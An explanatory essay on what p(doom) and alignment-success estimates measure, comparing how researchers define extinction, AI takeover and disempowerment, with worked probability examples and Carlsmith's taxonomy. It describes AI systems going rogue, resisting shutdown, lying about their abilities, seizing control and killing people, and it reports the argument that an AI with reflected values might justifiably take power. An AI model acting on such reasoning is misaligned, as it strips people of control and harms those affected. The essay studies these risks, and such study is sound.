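# What estimates of AI alignment success measure, and why they seem to contradict each other

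## What an estimate of alignment success has to specify

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers, company executives and forecasters often publish probabilities that this work will succeed or, more often, that it will fail and bring disaster, and their figures cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists five probabilities of disaster, given by people who were answering different questions. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same award, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50%. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy gave almost 100%.

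The economists Growiec and Prettner took the numbers from the *List of p(doom) values*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI warns that the people on its list do not share a definition of p(doom) and that many never specify a time horizon.

### The basic terms

Most of the estimates concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task, or systems on the way to it. People most often fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the intentions of the people who built and use them. Growiec and Prettner also count as a takeover a world in which people willingly hand over their decisions to AI, to cut costs or keep up with competitors. An existential catastrophe is broader and includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

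P(doom) is an informal name for the probability someone assigns to a disastrous outcome from AI, and what counts as doom depends on the speaker. Growiec and Prettner use two meanings in a single paper. They define P(doom) in a footnote as the probability of human extinction within this century, but their model also includes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its say over the future, whether or not people survive.

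All these numbers are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person expects something to happen. Anyone can check the 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn of 400 white and 600 black balls by drawing repeatedly, but nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) argues that probabilities still make sense for such one-off events. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that may favour either side, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails, even though we know very different amounts about each. A probability therefore describes the balance between outcomes but not how much evidence supports it, so readers have to ask about the evidence separately.

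Forecasters who make many predictions can be judged by their track record. If a forecaster is good, about 17% of the events they give a 17% chance will happen. Predictions of human extinction can't be scored this way. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) notes that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, requires any prediction to have an objective measure and a deadline. Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Forecasters can still specify both the measure and the deadline, whether or not anyone will be alive to check the result.

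### The quarrel over P(doom)

Many published figures supply neither. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term partly for this reason. King says it can mean the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It can also mean the probability that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) or superintelligence. Each version depends on a different disputed question. One person may doubt that language models can ever become generally intelligent, while another doubts that superintelligence will be hard to align. If both only quote a percentage, they can argue without noticing that their doubts are about different things.

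A reader's comment under King's post gives an invented example of how this ambiguity can mislead people. Alice puts her P(doom) at 90%, meaning the probability that humanity loses control of its future. Bob puts his at 5%, but he counts only extinction. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Alice takes Bob for an optimist, though he is slightly more pessimistic than she is about the event that worries her. The same ambiguity appears in *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but roughly four respondents would have been reporting the probability of a different event from everyone else.

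Yudkowsky also dislikes the practice, despite being near the top of every such list. The LessWrong forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints Yudkowsky's objections: people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, most have no training in expressing beliefs this way, and the number has come to work as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

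The defenders concede much of this. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, grants that people mean different things by the term and does not recommend spreading it, but argues that the question is useful when talking to someone who works at an AI company. An answer below 1% suggests that the person has not met the main arguments, an answer of 80% shifts the conversation to what the person should be doing, and either answer leads naturally to asking why. Alexander adds that the usual alternative, a word like "unlikely", is worse because it covers both 5% and 25%, and people would act differently on the two.

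That defence works in conversation, where asking Bob "why?" would have revealed that he was not counting disempowerment. Readers who see a number in a table or a headline can't ask, and they may think it is firmer than it is. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that insiders hear "20%" as roughly "unlikely but far from impossible". The public is used to rain forecasts and surgery odds, and assumes that an expert reached the figure by a well-understood procedure. A published estimate therefore has to include a definition of what it measures.

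### Five things a complete estimate states

A full definition of alignment success specifies the outcome, the time horizon, the developers, whose goals the AI serves, which causes of failure count, and the conditions.

The outcome is the exact event whose probability is being estimated. For an estimate of success, it is the success criterion. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. PauseAI defines "doom" much more broadly, including a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population or the collapse of society after a cyberattack. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) would call many such events catastrophic, meaning that they affect at least about a tenth of the world's people. They reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity can never recover its full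 potential. If humanity fully recovered from a plague that killed a large part of the population, the plague would therefore count as doom under PauseAI's definition but would not be existential under Grey and Segerie's.

The time horizon is the period within which the event must happen or failure must be avoided. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Unlike most estimates, this one specifies both an outcome and a deadline. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses P(doom) for the chance that AI kills us at any time. This difference matters most for people who expect trouble late. Someone who thinks that today's language models will stall and that whatever replaces them will be hard to align can give a low P(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100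 without contradiction.

People who estimate alignment success rarely say which developers they mean. An engineer who is confident of aligning the company's next model is talking about one company. Some people mean the leading lab (the developer with the most capable AI at the time in question), and others mean everyone who could build a dangerous system. P(doom) normally covers everyone's AI, so it cannot be compared directly with a company's confidence in its own models.

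An estimate also has to specify whose goals the AI serves. In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, even if they want to design a plague. Growiec and Prettner use "alignment" for something much more demanding, the compatibility of an AI's goals with the long-run flourishing of humankind, which would rule out helping to design a plague.

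An estimate also has to specify which causes it counts. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI that may work exactly as designed; misalignment, where the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, which arise unintentionally as AI spreads through economies and governments, for instance by concentrating power or making people dependent. An estimate of doom may include all of these or only misalignment. Growiec and Prettner's model leaves out misuse and accidents, yet they fit it to figures from PauseAI, whose definition includes an AI-made bioweapon, so part of a figure may reflect a danger that the model omits.

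An estimate's conditions are what it takes as given, such as that somebody builds superintelligence or that developers make no special effort at safety. Yudkowsky writes, "You want action-conditional doom", meaning a probability for each course of action that people might take. A commenter on King's post similarly objects that P(doom) without a condition starts to look like a constant of nature, when it might be far lower under an effective global system of AI regulation than if nobody acts.

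With these five parts in hand, a vague claim such as "alignment has a 90% chance" can turn into several quite different ones:

1. If the leading lab builds superintelligence before 2040, there is a 90% chance that the system spends its first year trying to do what the lab wants, whatever that is.
2. There is a 90% chance that no AI from any developer takes over the world before 2100 against the intentions of its builders and users, given whatever precautions people end up taking and counting the futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.
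3. If several developers build superintelligence before 2040 with no more safety work than they do now, there is a 90% chance that humanity still has its say over the future in 2100, where misuse and gradual dependence count as causes of failure alongside takeover.

One person could give these statements 90%, 95% and 40% without contradiction. An obedient superintelligence in the hands of a would-be dictator would make the claim about the leading lab true. A worldwide ban on superintelligence that held until 2100 would almost guarantee that there is no takeover, even if no one had aligned anything. A ban would not raise the probability of the claim about humanity's say in 2100, because that claim assumes that the systems exist.

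### Three rules of probability

We can compare such claims because, if A cannot happen without B, A cannot be more likely than B. Humanity cannot go extinct without being permanently disempowered, so someone who gives disempowerment by 2100 a probability of 30% can give extinction by 2100 any probability up to 30%. If they give extinction 10%, they give humanity a 90% chance of surviving and a 70% chance of keeping its say over the future. The same rule applies to deadlines, so Hubinger, who gives a probability of more than 10% within a decade, must also give more than 10% by 2100, because anything that happens in the next ten years happens by 2100.

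The probabilities of "success" and "failure" sum to 1 only when exactly one of the two must happen. Suppose someone expects extinction with 20% probability, a flourishing future with 50%, and a drab but survivable one with 30%. Subtracting 20% from 100% gives the chance of survival, and reporting that as an 80% chance of a good future overstates it by 30 points. It is easy to make a similar mistake with PauseAI's entry for Hinton, which notes that he called good outcomes for humanity "kinda 50-50". By itself, that leaves open how much of the other half is doom. (Hinton has also spoken of doom directly, but his numbers have varied. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations, has him putting the existential threat above 50% in 2024, and Harford reports a later interview in which he called 10% "not unreasonable".) When success and failure can happen together, their probabilities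 may add up to more than 1. A 60% chance that developers achieve intent alignment is compatible with a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, provided that there is at least a 10% chance that people use intent-aligned AI to cause a catastrophe.

A conditional probability, written P(A | C), is the probability of A assuming that C holds, and it can differ greatly from P(A). Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, has a P(doom) of 40% on the group's list, with a note that the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Suppose that 50 of those 60 percentage points are futures with a successful pause, and that a pause always prevents doom. Futures without a pause then total 50%, and doom accounts for 40 of those 50 points, so he could fairly report the same beliefs as a P(doom) of 40% or a P(doom | no pause) of 80%.

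Growiec and Prettner's model works by chaining such conditions together. They write *p*₁ for the probability that AI able to outdo people at every economically valuable task arrives in the period considered, *p*₂ for the probability that it then takes over, *p*₃ for the probability that an AI which takes over is misaligned, and *p*₄ for the probability that one which starts out aligned cannot be corrected when its goals later prove wrong. Doom follows from misalignment at the start or from failure to correct it afterwards:

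P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

They then try values that they made up for illustration and that are not any expert's estimates. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. The totals nearly match, but if the AI arrives, the probability of doom is 37.5% with the first set and still about 20% with the second, which treats arrival as certain. Another scenario uses 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In it, an AI that takes over has a 90% chance of being aligned at that point, and P(doom) is 15%, nearly half of it from AI that was initially aligned.

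## Extinction, takeover and permanent disempowerment are different failures

When the risk of human extinction from AI became popular news in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several insiders' estimates side by side. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's number is higher, but it has no deadline and could include many futures in which people survive. If it consisted of 12 percentage points for extinction within a decade and 13 for all other very bad outcomes, the two estimates would agree about extinction.

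### Four outcomes and how they overlap

Extinction means that no human is left alive, but if technology can copy or rewire people, the definition also has to say who counts as alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts extinction if every human is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and the takeover is the cause. He counts people as alive if they agree to let an AI copy their minds onto a computer, and as dead if an AI rewires them into someone else against their will. If a well-informed humanity chose to end itself, Greenblatt would not call that extinction.

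An AI takeover is a change in who is in control. Christiano defined it in 2023 as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about helping them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", and said that even the US president would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Neither description requires anyone to die, but Christiano thinks a takeover would still end human self-determination.

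Permanent disempowerment is broader than takeover, because humanity can lose its influence over the future to something other than a rebellious AI. Calling an outcome an existential catastrophe is a judgement about how much has been lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea, defined it by the lost potential of all intelligent life that began on Earth, not just humanity's.

Extinction implies permanent disempowerment, and by most people's values it is also an existential catastrophe. It does not imply a takeover, because terrorists could kill everyone with a plague designed by an obedient AI. A takeover implies permanent disempowerment if nobody ever reverses it, but it does not imply extinction. Permanent disempowerment implies neither of the other two, because a small group could use obedient AIs to rule the world permanently.

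People disagree about whether permanent disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe, because that depends on what the new rulers do with the future. But an existential catastrophe can certainly happen while people are still fully in charge. Christiano's examples of ruining the future without a takeover include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

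### Hard cases

Most respondents to the informal forum poll did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll listed eleven futures, from a suffering catastrophe to a rich but very unequal world, and asked respondents for the mildest one they would still call doom. In one of these futures, an AI takes control without bloodshed and gently prevents people from settling space or building a rival AI, while human welfare rises fast. The pollster called this doom because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved in the long run.

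Assuming artificial general intelligence is developed, the pollster put mass loss of life at 15% and disempowerment without mass loss of life at 60%. The pollster's probability of doom is therefore 15% if doom requires mass death and 75% if disempowerment is enough. One participant objected to the middle of the scale, arguing that people who are powerless, useless and in the way "just end up dead". For someone who believes this, the choice of definition hardly matters, because disempowerment would nearly always lead to extinction soon afterward.

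People might also hand over power willingly. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that civilisation could drift towards outcomes nobody wants even if every AI faithfully served some person or group. He said the trouble would start in the economy, as people lost their jobs and became unemployable, and that the result might look like growth for its own sake.

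Researchers disagree about whether a handover of control to AIs counts as a takeover. Growiec and Prettner say it does. Greenblatt says it does not if the AIs gained their power through deals with people and the AIs largely kept those deals. Under Christiano's 2023 definition, the answer depends on the AIs' values, and rule by AIs that share ours is not a takeover, however completely people have given up control.

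A third difficult case is a war that is fought with weapons AI made possible and kills most people. Christiano says he wouldn't describe such deaths as "from AI", though he doubts the distinction would comfort many people. If the survivors recover completely, none of the four terms applies, despite the billions of deaths.

| What happens | Extinction | AI takeover | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
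|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power for good and people live well | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| People willingly give AIs power for good | No | Disputed | Yes | Depends on what the AIs do |
| Most people die in an AI-enabled war and the survivors recover | No | No | No | No |
| Terrorists kill everyone with an AI-designed plague | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People stay in charge and create a permanent dystopia | No | No | No | Yes |

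### One set of beliefs, three success rates

In April 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities for different outcomes, largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had given on a podcast. The listed probabilities reflect one person's beliefs at one time, so they show how much an estimate can change with the choice of outcome alone.

He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 were for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9. He gave 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. That total includes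 the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and another 15% for other irreversible mistakes in a period of very fast change.

We can't add 22%, 20% and 46%, because they overlap. Splitting them into outcomes that exclude each other gives:

| Outcome | Probability | Takeover | Most people die within ten years | Future irreversibly messed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
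| Takeover, and most people survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover or mass death, but another irreversible mistake | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

So Christiano could have reported a 78% chance that humanity avoids a takeover, an 80% chance that most people survive the first decade of powerful AI, or a 54% chance that humanity keeps a good future within reach. The first two figures nearly match only by coincidence, since AIs could take over and leave eight billion people alive, or a war fought with AI could kill most people without an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner list "about 50%" for Christiano, which is close to his 46% estimate for the broadest category of failure and more than twice his 22% estimate for takeover.

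Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might put the same belief at 33% one day and 66% the next, so the difference between 78% and 80% isn't meaningful. The 46% must still be at least as high as either of the other totals, because it includes both. All of the estimates assume that people will try to prevent these outcomes. Christiano told a commenter that he would raise the probability of a takeover to about 50% if no one tried to avoid it.

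Dividing 11% by 22% gives one half, but this may understate the share of takeovers in which most people die. One commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no such limit. If there were another 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people later, the share would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano replied to a related question that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years. The share could still be higher than half, because a takeover in year nine could kill most people in year twelve.

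He also conceded that he had used the 9% imprecisely. By "most humans die" he meant that more than half do, but he added the 9% to the total for a ruined future as if it were roughly the probability of extinction. If humanity often recovered from such a disaster, the 46% would be a little too high.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, noticed a larger misunderstanding. Christiano gave 46% to a kind of outcome that Dai considered 80–90% likely, and Dai had thought Christiano's probability for it was closer to 20% than to 50%. If it had been 20%, they would have been 60 to 70 points apart. They actually disagreed by 34 to 44 points, so more than a third of the gap Dai had assumed came from comparing different outcomes.

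Another commenter's rough calculation included a category that Christiano's list lacks, futures that fit none of the expected descriptions, and gave it 33%. The commenter gave 31% to doom, including 24% from takeover, and 36% to "fine". Subtracting doom from 100% would suggest a 69% chance of success, almost double the 36% that the commenter called fine. The commenter added that many people might live reasonably well in about half of the takeover scenarios, which would lower the probability of everyone dying to 15–20%.

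### Christiano's newer estimates

Christiano has since published new numbers for loss of control, but for different periods. When he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By mid-November he was more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He changed his view partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced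 in about a month.

Christiano's clearest revision is to his one-year estimate, which more than doubled in under ten weeks. It is harder to tell how far he has moved since 2023. His old 22% estimate for takeover had no deadline, so it is consistent with a 15% risk over three years and another 7 percentage points after that. If the three-year estimate has since risen in proportion to the one-year estimate, it would now be about 37%, above the old 22%, but that is an extrapolation. In Toronto, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, though he hoped that governments would slow it down.

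These newer numbers are all about control, so they do not update the 20% for mass death or the 46% for a ruined future. Christiano is vaguer about deaths, writing that if humanity loses control of superintelligence, "most people could die". In the lecture he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. Wells's subheading for the report, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is far stronger than the lecture's opening passage about takeover. Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This could be true even if the probability were below 50%, because the rest is divided among heart disease, cancer and every other cause.

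### How many people would a takeover kill?

Christiano's 2023 numbers imply that about half of all takeovers kill most people within the decade. Other researchers have separately estimated how often a takeover leads to extinction, which lets us turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction. In 2026 a forum user asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave a probability of about 35% for an AI takeover in that time, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover leads to extinction about 25% of the time and, on average, kills about half of the people alive when it happens.

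Multiplying 0.35 by 0.25 gives a probability of extinction of about 9%, and multiplying 0.35 by 0.5 gives expected deaths of about 18% of everyone alive, averaged over futures with and without a takeover. Shlegeris's estimates therefore imply a 65% chance of avoiding takeover for ten years and roughly a 91% chance of avoiding extinction from such a takeover. The 26-point difference is the probability that AIs take over and at least some people survive.

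The 9% doesn't quite measure what the forum user asked about, because Greenblatt allows 300 years between the takeover and the last death. An AI that seized power in 2035 and let humanity die out in 2300 would count. The probability of extinction from takeover within ten years must therefore be lower than 9%, but the two estimates don't show by how much.

Greenblatt gets 25% by adding the probabilities of three ways in which ruling AIs might kill everyone. The main one is industrial expansion, in which factories and power plants spread until they boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. Keeping people alive through this would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have some such motive, and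 a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because several AIs are racing each other and any that delayed would fall behind. Slight concern is therefore about 70% likely to save people (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, after allowing for the possibility that some AIs care a great deal about people and others don't want to expand quickly. AIs that actively want to kill people, and killing during the struggle for power, add roughly 4 percentage points each, which brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed overall is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

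These estimates depend heavily on the 85%. A reader of the notes for Redwood Research accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, reasoning that if developers had instilled any real concern for humans, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. On that view, most takeovers end in extinction. Another forecaster, comparing estimates with Greenblatt, expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% probability of takeover, that would raise expected deaths from 18% to 31% of everyone alive, with the probability of takeover unchanged. This forecaster also counted the survival of a tiny remnant of humanity "in zoo-like conditions" as equivalent to extinction, which is inconsistent with Greenblatt's definition.

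Greenblatt points out that AIs with a slight preference for keeping people alive might still destroy the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter. Even if a takeover kills no one, humanity is disempowered and the future is probably much worse. Greenblatt therefore thinks that moderate disagreements about the death toll should not change what people do about the risk, and Christiano says much the same about his own priorities. Both are estimating the likelihood of the failure they work to prevent, whereas most of the public wants to know whether they will survive.

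### What people mean by disempowerment

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by asking about extinction and disempowerment together. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, whom the organisers describe as leaders and key thinkers in the field. The respondents' comments show that they were not all estimating the same thing, even though the question specified an outcome and a deadline.

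One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another thought that permanent disempowerment requires humanity to lose both control and nearly all of its values. This excludes futures in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of those values, even if AIs are then in charge. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. This respondent was evidently counting some futures that the other two excluded.

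Another respondent asked how much control most of us have over our time even today. If disempowerment means that individuals have little control over their lives, it has already happened to many people, so to describe something new the word has to mean humanity losing its collective say. Another respondent expected extinction to follow if humans ceded control, whatever alignment methods they used, so for this person the two halves of the question were nearly the same.

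These readings can produce very different answers. Suppose a respondent gives 5% to extinction before 2100, 15% to AIs taking over and discarding human values, 30% to people permanently handing power to AIs that keep those values, and 50% to people staying in charge. If she takes the question literally, she counts the first three outcomes and answers 50%. If she excludes successors who share our values, she counts only the first two and answers 20%. The survey's published answers can't be corrected for this because few respondents explained which reading they used.

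### How low P(doom) can coexist with near-certain catastrophe

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the most extreme version of the ambiguity. He starts from Bostrom's definition, which counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives. Suppose that superintelligent AIs leave humanity the Solar System and take the rest of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. Many people would be content with that and wouldn't call it doom, but Nesov argues that it is clearly an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity has lost almost everything it could have had. Someone could therefore consistently hold a P(doom) of 20% and a probability of existential catastrophe of 90–98%. The difference of 70 to 78 percentage points would be the probability that people survive with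 a tiny share of the universe and can never get more.

Nesov expects such worlds because AIs that retain a little human-like concern from their training could keep humanity alive using almost none of their resources, but would have to give up a great deal to share the galaxies. Greenblatt reasons similarly about survival, but Nesov draws attention to what the survivors don't get.

When a term is ambiguous, people may defend a modest claim while others hear a bigger one. Ben Mann of Anthropic put the probability of "x-risk" (existential risk) at 0–10%. That is an ordinary view if Mann meant extinction, but Nesov thinks it is a relatively unusual one if Mann meant Bostrom's concept, because it then implies at least a 90% chance that humanity keeps most of its potential. Conversely, someone who counts moderate disempowerment as doom can announce a very high P(doom) while privately giving extinction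 only a 50% chance.

Several readers objected that mild disempowerment isn't doom. One argued that most people judge the future against what they have now, and that failing to obtain distant galaxies nobody has ever used does not belong in the same category as violent death. The same reader thought "existential" was the wrong word for Bostrom to choose, because in ordinary English an existential war is one that might destroy a country, not one that only limits its growth. Nesov accepted that "doom" rarely includes slight disempowerment, but held that losing all but one star is not slight.

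It's also unclear how large a loss counts as drastic. One commenter suggested more than 99.999%, since a future with 1% of humanity's potential might still be wonderful. Even by that standard, keeping only the Solar System would be a drastic loss. A harder objection to answer is that Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which would include AIs that people build. If they filled the galaxies with something valuable, no catastrophe would have occurred on this definition, even if humans had no part in it. Nesov's 90–98% therefore depends both on a forecast that AIs will take nearly everything and on the view that what they do with it is worth much less than what humanity would have done.

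Nesov proposes that people drop the word "doom" and each say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is. Even giving a second number alongside P(doom) helps. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his P(doom). A forum commenter who considered that share far too high gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of one sixth. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, though the commenter's P(doom) is five times Buterin's.

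## Avoiding catastrophe versus solving alignment in full

Humanity could avoid extinction, takeover and permanent disempowerment without anyone learning how to align a superintelligence. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the lower figure holds even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple therefore gives at least a 92% chance that AI doesn't cause human extinction even without that progress, which is different from a 92% chance of solving alignment.

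### Carlsmith's taxonomy

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out the difference in detail, starting from two goals he calls Safety and Benefits.

Carlsmith defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, his term for an AI takeover. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about what it can do. Humanity has lost control when rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. The AIs don't have to plan this together, just as humans became the dominant species without any one group arranging it. This definition of safety is narrow. Carlsmith doesn't count it as a loss of control if a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI obeys, or if people willingly let AIs run their governments, however badly things turn out.

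Getting the benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. A dictator who could use AI to cure cancer but chooses not to would still count as having that benefit. People might get the main benefits without building superintelligent agents, which are AIs that make and carry out long-term plans. They could instead use AIs with narrower abilities, AIs only somewhat better than people, or human minds copied onto computers.

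A world that loses control has failed on the alignment problem. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and calls achieving both "victory".

He then asks what people did about superintelligent agents. They avoided the problem if they never built any. They handled it if they built some and kept control, but never became able to use the agents' main abilities safely. They might, for example, have been able to trust the agents only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment. They solved the problem if they also became able to get the agents' best work on the main useful tasks without any of them going rogue. Solving the problem always brings victory, while avoiding or handling it brings victory if people get the benefits some other way and costly non-failure if they don't.

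Suppose that someone has the following (invented) beliefs about how things will stand in 2060:

| Outcome | Probability | Control kept | Victory | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided, without the main benefits | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Avoided, with the benefits from other sources | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handled, without the main benefits | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Handled, with the benefits from other sources | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
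| Solved | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control to superintelligent agents | 20% | No | No | No |

This person gives a probability of 80% to avoiding a loss of control, 45% to victory and 25% to solving alignment. If we assume somebody builds superintelligent agents, only the last four rows remain, and they total 60%. The probability of solving alignment then rises to 25/60, or about 42%, while the probability of avoiding a loss of control falls to 40/60, or about 67%.

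News can also raise one probability while lowering the other. If this person became certain that governments would enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence until 2060, the chance of keeping control would rise to 100% (the invented beliefs include no other way to lose it) and the chance of having solved alignment would fall to zero. Carlsmith wants to keep this option open and thinks we should accept costly non-failure if we have to. He focuses on solving alignment because he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents soon, whether or not avoiding them would be wiser.

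### Stricter standards, and one weaker one

Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved if, before any loss of control has happened, someone gains safe use of an AI just capable enough to count as superintelligent. This is a weaker standard than the word "solved" suggests, and he describes four more demanding ones that he sets aside.

Safety at all scales requires that people could build even the most powerful AI agents possible and use them safely. Carlsmith doesn't think we should try to plan that far ahead, because whoever has solved the problem in his sense can ask a superintelligence to help with the next generation. If it tries its hardest and reports that it can't find a safe way to go further, people working alone wouldn't have found one either.

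Fully competitive safety goes further by requiring that developers be able to scale up safely while keeping pace with their most reckless rivals. The alignment tax therefore has to be close to zero. Carlsmith thinks the tax only needs to be low enough to prevent a loss of control given the competition that actually exists.

Permanent safety means that the world is forever secure against a loss of control, either because people know how to build stronger AI safely or because nobody is building it. Carlsmith suspects that anyone who wants this much finality is trying to control the future too tightly. Complete alignment requires superintelligences that fully share the values we would endorse after ideal reflection.

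Carlsmith also describes a much weaker standard, near-term safety, which requires only avoiding loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences. Solving alignment doesn't guarantee even near-term safety, because a developer might gain safe use of a superintelligence when a rogue AI is already loose, or might have too little power compared with less careful rivals. So someone can, without contradiction, give a 60% chance to somebody solving alignment this century and a 50% chance to humanity losing control this century, as long as they give at least a 10% chance to both happening.

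| Standard | Does solving the problem guarantee it? | Does it guarantee that the problem is solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety | No | No |
| Permanent safety | No | No |
| Safety at all scales | No | Yes |
| Fully competitive safety | No | Yes |
| Complete alignment | No | Not necessarily |

Fully competitive safety implies safety at all scales, which implies solving the problem, which implies victory. Permanent safety is not part of this chain, because a permanent ban on superintelligence would achieve it without solving the problem. Even fully competitive safety doesn't imply permanent safety, since developers who can scale safely may still choose to scale unsafely.

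Even a completely aligned AI might cause what Carlsmith defines as a loss of control. An AI with the values we would reach on full reflection might conclude that those values require it to take power from us as we are now. Nobody would have intended that, so it would meet his definition. He accepts that a loss of control could be good, for example if the rogue AI had better values than the human dictator it replaced.

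### Is the definition too broad?

In an online discussion, one reader gave two reasons for thinking Carlsmith's definition was too broad. The first was that if an obedient superintelligence exists but people miss out on its benefits because they misuse it or fail to cooperate, Carlsmith would apparently have to say that nobody had solved alignment. Carlsmith replied that his definition requires only access to the benefits, and that he had chosen the word "access" to cover such cases.

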